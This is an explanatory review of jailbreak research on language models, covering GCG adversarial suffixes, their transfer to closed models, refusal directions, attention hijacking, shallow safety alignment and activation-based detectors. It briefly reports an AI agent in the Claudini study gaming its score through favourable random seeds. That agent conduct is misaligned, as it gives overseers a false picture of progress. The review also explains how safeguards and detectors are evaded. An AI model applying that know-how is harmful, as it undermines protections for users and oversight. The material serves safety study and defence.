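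On Llama 2, a single universal suffix succeeded on 84% of new requests, while suffixes optimised for individual requests succeeded on only 56%, even though fitting a suffix to one request is the easier task. Averaging gradients over several requests may smooth out misleading ones. Luck may also have played a part, because the 84% comes from a single suffix. The result shows that a very effective universal suffix existed for that model, but not how reliably the search finds one.

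Later tests of GCG on the same model produced lower rates. The 19.5% that Liu, Xie and colleagues improved on was for a universal suffix, tested with HarmBench's requests and judge. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, measured 17.2% on HarmBench's requests. They also tried random suffixes without any search, which succeeded on 8.1%, probably partly because the model would have answered some of those requests anyway. These studies used different requests, judges and settings from the original, so the gap does not show that the 84% was an error, but it does make 84% a poor estimate of what GCG normally achieves on Llama 2.

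The measured success rate depends on the judge, as it did for templates. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored the same attacks both by searching the responses for refusal phrases and by using GPT-4o as a judge. On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the success rate was 93.3% by phrase search and 62.6% by GPT-4o. On a Llama model with one billion parameters, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, GPT-4o counted 4.0% of attacks as successes on AdvBench and 12.3% on a set of harmful programming requests.

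Tan and colleagues, who work at an AI security company, conclude that larger models resist GCG better because their losses are harder to optimise. Their experiment is a weak test of that. The three models come from different developers, and GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so an affirmative opening may not determine the answer. The search also used only 20,000 evaluations (100 candidates at each of 200 steps), less than a tenth of the number in the 2023 experiments, and a larger model may need more.

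Some of the suffixes are less random than they look. Zou and colleagues found a fragment that reads like an instruction to repeat the first sentence and begin with "Sure", which is close to the target. The program had started from arbitrary text, and its only information about grammar came from the model's probabilities. It had in effect produced the same opening instruction that people were already writing into templates. Other fragments contained English words but no recognisable instruction.

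### Transfer to commercial models in 2023

The result that drew attention was that these suffixes also worked on models whose weights the researchers had never seen. Zou and colleagues made two suffixes on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and a third on those two plus two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. They tried them on 388 requests:

| What follows the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
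|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes in a row | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the above suffixes (ensemble) | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

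People usually quote the ensemble figures, which count a request as a success if at least one of four suffixes works (the three short ones and the long one that joins them). The best single short suffix reached 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4. For PaLM 2, the researchers also generated eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any complied, so its column is not comparable with the others.

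Zou and colleagues give different figures elsewhere in the same paper. They report success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the introduction, and 87.9% and 53.6% respectively in a later summary. The figures in the table are the safest to use because the paper states the number of requests and the counting rule behind them.

Joining the suffixes made the attack much more successful on GPT-3.5 but less successful on GPT-4, which often failed to parse the longer input and replied with a request for clarification. Where GPT-3.5 still refused, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request, which brought the success rate close to 100%. That rate therefore reflects the manual changes to the requests as well as the suffixes.

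Claude 2 was the exception, at 2.1%, or about eight of 388 requests. Zou and colleagues suspected that a separate filter in the chat interface blocked some prompts before they reached the model. They also warned against reading the lower rates on newer models as proof of better alignment. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses, and in research on image classifiers, attacks transfer much better between a model and its imitators than between unrelated models. GPT-3.5 may have been vulnerable partly because the suffixes were optimised on a model that imitated it.

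They shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, and expected the examples in the paper to stop working soon. The table describes those services as they were in mid-2023.

### Why a longer search can transfer less well

The suffix with the lowest loss may not be the best attack on other models. In a run by Zou and colleagues on the four Vicuna and Guanaco models, the transfer success rate rose during the first half of the 500 steps as the loss fell sharply. In the second half, the loss flattened and the transfer rate began to decline.

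They interpret this as overfitting to the source models. The program measures only the loss on those models, so any swap that lowers it counts as an improvement. Many early improvements probably exploit something that language models have in common, such as a tendency to follow an instruction about how to begin a response. Later improvements are smaller and more likely to depend on peculiarities of Vicuna and Guanaco. A swap that exploits these peculiarities at the expense of the suffix's general effect lowers the loss but makes the suffix work less well on other models. Adding more source models to the sum should make such swaps less likely, since exploiting a peculiarity of one model doesn't lower the loss on the others.

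The finding also affects the table of transfer results. For each run, the researchers used the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps, which was probably not the one that would have transferred best.

Later work shows that transfer depends heavily on the pair of models. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. The researchers describe Llama 3.2 as the more strongly aligned of the two, so a suffix strong enough to overcome its defences may be more than strong enough to overcome Qwen's. Within a single model, some suffixes made for one request also worked on others, although the search had not optimised for this. Several later methods aim to improve transfer, including AmpleGCG, which Tan and colleagues list as an extension of GCG.

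### Position, speed and automated improvement

GCG puts its string after the request, and most later work kept that position without testing it. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) optimised strings to go either before or after the request, on five open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used 100 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge, and also tested each string in the other position.

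| Model | Made and tested before the request | Made before, tested in both places | Made and tested after the request | Made after, tested in both places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 2 | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

The optimised string works better before the request on Qwen2.5 and after it on Mistral. Testing both positions raises the success rates, but some of the gain would come just from giving the attacker a second attempt.

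Moving a string had the largest effect when Eddoubi and colleagues tried it on a different model. Strings made as suffixes on Llama 2 succeeded on 24% of requests with Vicuna in their original position, and on 73% when success in either position counted. A test that tries known strings only as suffixes can badly understate transfer. On Llama 2, most layers gave more attention to the request than to a successful string placed before it. Any explanation that suffixes work by hijacking attention would have to account for this.

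In the same experiments, transfer depended strongly on the receiving model. Strings from the other four models succeeded on 52% to 73% of requests with Vicuna, at most 5% with Qwen2.5 and at most 1% with Llama 2. Eddoubi and colleagues give no rates for plain requests, so some of Vicuna's successes may again be requests it would have answered without any string.

GCG computes its gradient with a backward pass through the model, which is slow. Ciosek and colleagues instead predicted the gradient from the model's internal activations, using a linear formula they had fitted to examples beforehand. They left the rest of GCG unchanged, including the evaluation of each candidate by its actual loss. Success rates were similar, at 19.4% with predicted gradients and 17.2% with exact ones for Llama 2 on HarmBench, and 50.9% and 49.4% for Qwen2.5-3B. Where the attack worked at all, the faster version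 produced between 2 and 2.4 times as many successes per unit of time. This excludes the time needed to fit the formula, and an attacker may have to refit it for each model and set of requests.

Neither version did well against Qwen3-4B, the newest of the three models. Both succeeded on about 5% of the HarmBench requests and on none of the 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another benchmark.

Hofer and colleagues went further and proposed replacement tokens at random, again keeping the candidate with the lowest actual loss. In their prompt injection tests on Qwen3-4B, this succeeded in about 33% of attempts, compared with about 25% for standard GCG. The comparison covers only one small model and two groups of tasks, but it agrees with the results for predicted gradients. GCG seems to work largely by trying many candidates and keeping the best, with the gradient as a rough and sometimes unnecessary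 guide. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion have also attacked models by random search over suffixes, without gradients. An attacker who doesn't need gradients may not need the weights either, and so may be able to attack a closed model if its interface reveals enough about the output probabilities.

The latest improvements come from AI agents, which in *Claudini* (2026) wrote new optimisers that outperformed more than 30 earlier ones. The agents repeatedly read the existing methods and their results, wrote a variant, tested it and used the outcome to plan the next one. Most of the gains came from combining published ideas and adjusting settings, and the researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm. The agents did much worse when they started with GCG alone instead of the whole collection of existing methods.

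In one run, an agent that had run out of real improvements began to game the score, for example by searching for favourable random seeds. Its reported loss fell sharply, but the changes did not help on targets it had not trained on. *Claudini* shows more broadly that researchers had not pushed the existing methods very far. A low success rate for GCG on its default settings may partly reflect a lack of tuning, and withstanding it is a fairly easy test for a model. The new optimisers still need gradients from the model they attack.

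### From open models to closed ones

A successful white-box search proves that the model still complies with some inputs it was trained to refuse, and that a program can find them with a moderate amount of computation. Closed models go through similar training and may well have such inputs too. Their developers hold the weights and can run the same search, but outsiders must either rely on a suffix transferring from another model or use a method that works from the closed model's outputs.

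Hofer and colleagues report the most recent figures on transfer to closed models, but they tested prompt injection instead of jailbreaks. They placed optimised tokens around an instruction hidden in material such as an e-mail, and counted a success only if an AI agent that read the material carried out the instruction. They optimised the tokens on Qwen3-4B and kept only those that had worked on that model at least once.

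| Model tested | String made for one task | Universal string |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Three larger Qwen3 models | 21.7% to 24.7% | 22.3% to 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The strings kept at least a third of their effect on other Qwen models, even one nearly 60 times the size of the source model. They had almost no effect on models outside the Qwen family. This fits the suggestion that transfer in 2023 was due in large part to Vicuna's close relation to ChatGPT.

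The gap between these results and the 86.6% on GPT-3.5 does not measure how much closed models have improved, because the attacks differed. Hofer and colleagues had to make an agent call the right tool with the right details, which is harder than getting a compliant answer. They also optimised on one small model, whereas the 2023 suffixes were optimised on two or four, and they did not combine several strings into an ensemble. A determined attacker could use more models and an ensemble. The results suggest that casual transfer of ordinary jailbreak suffixes from a small open model to the closed models of 2026 is unlikely to work, but they do not include a success rate for it.

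A failed transfer shows only that suffixes chosen for another model do not work on the closed model, which may still have an effective suffix of its own. In the same study, GPT-5 was somewhat more vulnerable to injections in readable English that a program had revised using GPT-5's responses.

On open models, by contrast, anyone can run the search directly. But someone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, as the makers of Dolphin did, and then needs no suffix. Suffixes optimised on open models are therefore most useful to researchers studying refusal and to attackers who hope to use them on a model they cannot retrain.

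## What happens inside the model

Anyone with a model's weights can record the numbers it computes between the prompt and the reply, change some of them, and see whether the reply changes. Researchers have studied both refusals and suffixes this way.

Most language models are transformers, which keep a long vector of numbers, called an activation, at each token's position. The activations pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention, the only process that moves information between positions, and it moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every available position a weight that sets how much it contributes. A suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the request's activations. The model computes the first word of its reply from the activation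 at the last chat-format token, so a suffix can affect that word only by changing what attention brings to that position.

### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in the activations that controls whether a model refuses. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

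r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

They computed this vector at every layer for each chat-format token that follows the request. They then used a separate set of instructions to choose the vector that best controlled refusal, and called its direction the refusal direction.

To erase the direction, they removed the part of every activation x that lies along it:

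x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If an activation had only two numbers and r̂ were (1, 0), removing the direction would change (3, 2) to (0, 2). To strengthen the direction, the researchers added r to the activations at one layer.

They tried both changes on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Unmodified, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Erasing the direction made them refuse far fewer of these requests and produce unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

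The direction does not account for every refusal. When Arditi and colleagues removed it from Llama-2-7B-Chat by editing the weights, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 79.9% without a system prompt but only 22.6% with the model's default one. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. Llama 2 could evidently still refuse without the direction, at least when instructed to be safe. The system prompt made little difference to the rates for the Qwen models.

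According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, Wollschläger and others later showed (in 2025) that whole families of directions, not just one, can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks the model can't do. Each kind has its own direction, but steering a model along any of them has much the same effect on how often it refuses. Treating refusal as a single direction is therefore a useful simplification for predicting behaviour, but a poor description of everything the model computes.

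Arditi and colleagues also left open what their direction represents. It might represent harm or danger, which then leads to refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that activations at the last token of the request mainly reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the last chat-format token mainly reflect whether the model will refuse.

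To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". Pushing the activations in the harmfulness direction changed the answer to something like "Certainly", while pushing them in the refusal direction still produced "No". The refusal direction therefore made the model sound as if it were declining, without changing its assessment of the request.

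Refusal depends partly on computation at the few chat-format tokens after the request, which sit between a suffix and the reply. When Zhao and colleagues left these tokens out, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%. The rates for Llama 2 and Qwen2 fell less, from nearly 100% to between 81% and 86%.

### What one suffix did to the direction

Arditi and colleagues examined one GCG-style suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of their models. They ran each of 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with random tokens of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the activations pointed strongly in the refusal direction for the instructions alone and for those with random tokens. With the suffix, the activations looked much like those for harmless instructions.

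The team then picked the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful instruction. When the suffix was added, they attended to the suffix instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped sharply. Random tokens did not have this effect, so the added length can't explain it.

A jailbroken model may still represent the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely in place. *HARC* (2026) offers a possible reason. In some layers, the refusal and harmfulness directions are nearly independent, so an input can suppress one without affecting the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, they diverge most in the late layers.

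### Why the opening words matter so much

Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this "shallow safety alignment". They gave chat models and the base models they came from the same harmful answers, one token at a time, and measured how much the models' predictions of the next token differed. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

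A base model can also appear safe if someone writes the start of a refusal for it. Llama-2-7B, before any safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When Qi and colleagues began its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that instructions seldom follow an apology. Safety training can therefore make a model appear safe by making refusals likely at the start of a reply and leaving most later predictions unchanged.

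The probability of a harmful answer shows why this can pass a test. If h₁ is the answer's first token and h_rest is everything after it,

Pr(answer | request) = Pr(h₁ | request) × Pr(h_rest | request, h₁)

Reducing the first factor to nearly zero makes the product tiny, even if the second factor stays close to 1. But once the reply begins with "Sure, here is", only the second factor matters, and training may hardly have changed it. A competing instruction in a template can produce this opening, GCG can search for a suffix that produces it, and a user with access to prefilling can write it directly.

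Qi and colleagues attribute the shortcut to a lack of training examples in which a model begins a harmful answer and then refuses. People who write ideal replies don't write such examples. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to start with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice in recovering from one.

They then supplied the missing practice by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows, together with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. The attacks became much less successful:

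| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG, the 330 other requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |

In the experiment, deeper training removed most of the effect of prefilling, which is good evidence that shallow training caused much of the weakness. It reduced the effect of GCG less, so a suffix may do more than make the model begin its response affirmatively.

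The problem did not end with the models of 2024. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that training in stages suppresses unsafe tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard training method does between positions 20 and 100 of the reply. The models trained in stages also resist prefilling better.

A model with shallow safety training can still represent harm well into a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the chat-format tokens that normally open a reply into the middle of one. The activations at those tokens clearly distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones, and more clearly the further the reply had gone. The activations at the reply's own words were much less informative. The model made little use of the distinction between harmful and harmless replies during ordinary generation.

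### How suffixes take over the last tokens

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif made the most detailed study of how GCG suffixes work, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025). They collected 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, from 300 GCG runs, including their intermediate steps, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions to make nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier trained for StrongREJECT graded the replies from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.65 counted as a success.

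The search had optimised each suffix for a single instruction, but most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the 741 instructions, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. Many suffixes also made prefilled attacks more successful, although prefilling already supplies the affirmative opening that GCG optimises suffixes to produce.

To find which part of the text a suffix acts through, the researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part at a time. Nearly all of the attacks failed when attention to the chat-format tokens was blocked, but blocking attention to parts of the reply stopped them only occasionally. The failures could have been due to the reply losing its affirmative opening, so the researchers repeated the test with "Sure" or various neutral tokens forced at the start of the reply. Nearly all the attacks still failed. When a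 full affirmative opening was prefilled, the same block stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes.

A second experiment tested whether this route alone was enough. The researchers paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same instruction. They reran each failed attack, copying in what attention had added at the chat-format tokens in the successful one. Most of the failed attacks now succeeded, even though their prompts were unchanged. Also copying the additions at the first few tokens of the reply raised the success rate slightly. So the suffix has most of its effect before the reply begins, at the same positions where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal.

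### Measuring dominance

To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of what attention adds at the last chat-format token comes from each part of the prompt. For one layer, let y be the whole addition and y_S the part that comes from a group of tokens S. The dominance score is

D_S = (y_S · y) / (y · y)

The score is the share of y that comes from S, counting only the component of S's contribution along y. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the rest of the prompt contributes (1, −1). Then y is their sum, (4, 0), so the suffix scores 12/16 = 0.75 and the rest scores 0.25. The scores of all the parts add up to 1.

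In one example, a GCG suffix supplied most of the addition in the later layers, while the instruction's share began to shrink from about the eighth layer. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this "hijacking". To see how unusual it is, they averaged the score over the upper half of the layers for 30 instructions, each followed by one of six kinds of suffix:

- random characters or words
- an irrelevant fact
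- a request about style
- a forceful demand for a harmless opening, such as a greeting
- a forceful demand for an affirmative opening and full cooperation
- a GCG suffix

GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as any of the other kinds.

More universal suffixes also tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes, the correlation between universality and dominance was 0.55 at the layer the researchers chose for the comparison, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B it was 0.62. Both correlations are moderate, so dominance explains only part of why some suffixes work more widely. The relation held even among attempts that the model refused, so high dominance is not merely a by-product of success.

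To test whether dominance makes a suffix universal or only correlates with universality, Ben-Tov and colleagues changed the search to reward attention from the chat-format tokens to the suffix. Suffixes made for one instruction then worked on a larger share of the others. The average share rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2-2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

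They also tried the reverse as a defence. They took the contributions from the user's text to the chat-format tokens and reduced the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. This requires neither retraining the model nor identifying which part of the text is a suffix.

| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after | Win rate on ordinary requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
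| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 65.6%, 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 35.2%, 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 54.3%, 52.7% |

The rates before the defence are identical because the researchers chose 60% of the test prompts from attacks that had worked. Attack success fell by more than half on every model, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by no more than one percentage point. But GCG had produced these suffixes without the defence in place. An attacker who knew about the defence could search for a suffix that spreads its influence over many weaker contributions.

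### Templates and strings in other positions

The handwritten jailbreak that demands an affirmative opening and full cooperation resembles the opening instructions in many templates. It dominated the chat-format tokens less than GCG suffixes did. This may be because readable instructions work more through their meaning, by giving the model a reason to comply, while optimised suffixes work more by crowding out the request.

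The study gives only limited support for this idea. The handwritten text was about 20 tokens long and came after the request, whereas a template is often hundreds of tokens long and surrounds the request. The difference is also one of degree, since Ben-Tov and colleagues describe handwritten jailbreaks as strong hijackers too. Starting the GCG search from a handwritten jailbreak gave the resulting suffixes a head start in dominance. The search began with meaningful text and ended with a better hijacker, which suggests that the two routes overlap.

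Strings placed before the request can succeed even when most layers attend mainly to the request, which further complicates the account. Eddoubi and colleagues also saw this in models other than Llama 2, though earlier layers attended more to the added string. They conclude that attention needs to be studied together with refusal directions.

Their result is compatible with the experiments on suffixes. They measured attention from the words of the target reply, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues studied what reaches the chat-format tokens. Unlike a suffix, a string before the request can also alter the activations at the request itself, because the request can attend to it. The model might then attend to the request as usual but receive altered information from it. Neither study tests this, but it would explain how an attack could succeed without drawing much attention at the end.

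### Suffixes optimised against the refusal direction

If suffixes work by weakening the refusal direction, a search could aim at that direction instead of at an affirmative opening. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They kept GCG's method of swapping tokens but replaced its loss with measures of how strongly the activations point in the refusal direction. The version that covered every layer and position did best when they judged success by the absence of refusal phrases. Two classifiers of harmful content gave a very different picture:

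| Treatment | No refusal phrase | Harmful, by LlamaGuard | Harmful, by HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard GCG suffix | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix aimed at the refusal direction | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Refusal direction erased | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The new suffix mostly removed the usual words of refusal without producing harmful answers. The phrase test counted even 39% of replies to plain requests as successes, though neither classifier found any of them harmful. Cakar and colleagues suggest that their best version worked because refusal is spread across many layers and positions, but they acknowledge that a broader target may simply give the search more information to use. Every version produced too few harmful answers for the comparison to show which explanation is right.

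The last row shows that the refusal direction still matters in this model. Erasing it led to harmful answers more than half the time, far more often than the suffixes did. The search ran for only 200 steps and tested one suffix per method, so a longer search might do better. So far, the evidence that the direction controls refusal is stronger than the evidence that targeting it is a good way to build a suffix.

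### From small models to frontier systems

Blocking attention, copying activations and erasing a direction are interventions, so they provide evidence of causation, not just association. That evidence applies to the models tested. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they analysed suffixes on a model with 1.8 billion. Ben-Tov and colleagues did most of their work on a model with 2 billion parameters and checked the main results on two others, the larger of which has 8 billion.

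Frontier systems are far larger and go through more safety training, and many reason at length before they answer. Any of these differences could change the mechanism. Reasoning, for example, may make the answer depend less on a few chat-format tokens. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to the best proprietary models.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that training reasoning models to resist jailbreaks created a direction of the same kind. Adding this direction to the original model made that model refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model removed the defence. At its strongest, the added direction also made the model refuse about 21% of harmless prompts. The experiment shows that a reasoning model can refuse through a single direction, at least after this training, but not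 that suffixes defeat reasoning models by suppressing such a direction.

### One signature for many suffixes

Two suffixes may have no words in common and still change the activations in the same way. A filter that reads only text would have to learn each one separately, or rely on a general feature such as high perplexity. A detector that reads activations could recognise both by their shared effect. Ben-Tov and colleagues found some support for this. They used successful and failed GCG attacks to compute a single direction that separates the two. How strongly a suffix pushed the activations in this direction also predicted how universal it was.

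Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, built a detector on a similar idea. It measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, giving a profile of 15 numbers. It then calculates how unusual that profile is compared with those of ordinary harmless and harmful prompts, and it needs no examples of jailbreaks. Ordinary harmless and harmful prompts each have a typical profile, while the suffix attacks produced inconsistent profiles that matched neither.

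The detector had an AUROC of 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen attack has a 99% chance of looking more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. However, Derya and Sunar had optimised these suffixes to suppress the refusal direction, so some of the similarity between the suffixes' profiles comes from that optimisation.

They had designed the attack to beat JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads activations but relies on fixed layers. JBShield's reported attack success rate was 0% in some settings, but suffixes made to evade it succeeded 46.2% of the time on average on Llama-3-8B. When they attacked the new detector with full knowledge of how it works, the best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. To beat the new detector, a suffix has to suppress refusal while keeping the profile of a harmless prompt, and these aims conflict.

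Such a detector is useful only against attacks that change the activations in the same way. A template written in ordinary prose, or a string placed before the request, may change them differently, so a detector calibrated on one kind of attack may need testing again on the others.

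## What surveys of the literature show about early use

Wang and colleagues describe early jailbreaks as hand-written templates such as DAN, followed by automated attacks that optimise either a template or a suffix. Whether template and suffix attacks dominated depends on what one counts, which could be the prompts users shared, the methods researchers published, or the attacks researchers used as baselines for comparison.

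Templates dominated among users. Almost all the prompts in Liu and colleagues' collection ask the model to pretend, and the largest groups in Shen and colleagues' collection are variants of a few frames. There is little sign that users shared suffixes. Liu and colleagues stopped collecting prompts in April 2023, three months before GCG appeared. Piet and colleagues, who trained their detector on prompts from the same website, treated optimised suffixes as a type missing from that data. Users may have shared suffixes in places that nobody studied, but the available evidence of suffixes comes from research papers.

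### Counting published methods

Xu and colleagues list 34 attacks and sort them into seven classes by their main mechanism. Counted by the years in their table, the attacks are distributed as follows:

| Class | How the attack works | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | Searches using gradients, output probabilities or similar signals | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Strategy | Applies a manipulative idea that people designed | 1 | 4 | 3 |
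| Model-driven | Has another model write or revise the prompt | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Multi-round | Builds up to the request over a conversation | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Flaw | Exploits a particular weakness, such as poor handling of rare languages | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shuffle | Reorders or slightly distorts the text | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Template | Alters complete, ready-made prompts | 1 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that the first three classes dominate, and those classes contain 23 of the 34 attacks. But they chose the attacks as representative examples, so the counts partly reflect their choices.

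Of the nine methods from 2023, only GCG is purely a suffix attack. AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer alter hand-written templates, while PAIR and TAP use a second model to write the prompt. The other four translate the request, encode it, or nest it inside another task or a story. DAN would be a tenth, but the table lists it under 2024, when Shen and colleagues' study appeared at a conference.

GCG started the family of suffix methods, most of which came after this early period. Six attacks in the log-probability class work only on individual tokens. GCG is the only one from 2023, and four of the others date from 2024.

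The publication dates also leave little time when suffixes and templates could have been the only jailbreak methods. GCG appeared in July 2023, GPTFuzzer in September, PAIR and AutoDAN in October, and TAP in December. Wei and colleagues had already tested Base64 when GCG came out.

### What counts as a template

Xu and colleagues' table contains only one template attack, but other researchers use the word much more broadly. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *AutoJailbreak*, divided black-box attacks into dynamic ones, which a program improves over repeated attempts, and static ones, which they label "malicious template-based". The proportion of template attacks changes enormously with the definition:

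| Classification | What "template" covers | Template attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Ready-made prompts that a program alters | 1 of 34 attacks |
| Lu and colleagues | Human-designed attacks that do not evolve | 18 of 27 black-box attacks |
| Wang and colleagues | Any readable prompt that a program optimises | 17 of 33 automated attacks |

Wang and colleagues class the remaining 16 automated attacks as suffix methods. Their scheme has only two categories for automated attacks, so every one counts as either a suffix or a template method. PAIR and TAP count as template methods, although neither relies on a fixed frame.

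The first two classifications have no template attacks in common. Lu and colleagues label five of the attacks in Xu and colleagues' table as template-based, but Xu and colleagues class three of these as strategy attacks, one as multi-round and one as a log-probability attack. The only template attack in Xu and colleagues' table is GPTFuzzer, which Lu and colleagues class as dynamic.

The attack in the log-probability class is the random search by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion. It places the request in a hand-written template and then searches for a suffix to add. It has been called a log-probability attack, a template attack and a suffix attack, and each label describes part of it.

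DAN is the clearest example in Xu and colleagues' table of a template in the strict sense, meaning fixed prose with a slot for the request. Several other strategy attacks also use a fixed frame, but change the request before inserting it. CodeAttacker, for example, presents the request as a programming task. Xu and colleagues classify it as a strategy attack, but attribute its consistent results to its "template-based design". If the whole strategy class is counted as templates, the number of template attacks rises from one to nine, the same as in the log-probability class.

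How successful templates appeared to be in 2024 also depended heavily on which prompts were counted as templates. Lu and colleagues call DAN and similar prompts "system prompts", and reserve "malicious templates" for attacks that use several turns or a special format such as Python. With no defence in place, the system prompts succeeded on 24.5% of attempts with GPT-3.5, and the malicious templates on 56.5%. The rates for Claude were 0.7% and 14.0%. On Vicuna, the system prompts succeeded more often, at 85.1% compared with 77.7%.

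*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, classifies attacks by the model ability they exploit, such as completing text, following instructions or generalising to new kinds of input, rather than as suffixes or templates. It also uses "suffix" for a readable phrase such as "Sure, here is", which a person can add without any search. The classification helps explain why attacks work, but it gives no count of suffixes or templates.

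### Baselines and a shared set of requests

Suffixes were more prominent as baselines than as a share of published methods, mainly because of GCG. Lu and colleagues called GCG "widely adopted", and it was the only white-box attack they tested a defence against. Their static attacks were DAN, Developer Mode and a prompt that forbids refusals, all from Liu and colleagues' collection. They also started GPTFuzzer's search with three templates from that collection. But they compared their own new attacks with PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, so by 2024 attacks driven by other models were standard baselines too.

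Zou and colleagues' benchmark, AdvBench, spread along with their attack. It gave researchers a common set of harmful requests, whatever attack they were testing. Xu and colleagues list the GCG paper twice, once as an attack and once among 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys. In 2025, Wang and colleagues still used AdvBench alongside HarmBench. In 2026, Dang and colleagues used both benchmarks to decide which layer of a model their defence should monitor. They checked how well attention patterns separated the benchmarks' requests from school mathematics problems.

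AdvBench was never the only option. Lu and colleagues wrote 96 requests of their own, and Xu and colleagues took 200 from HarmBench.

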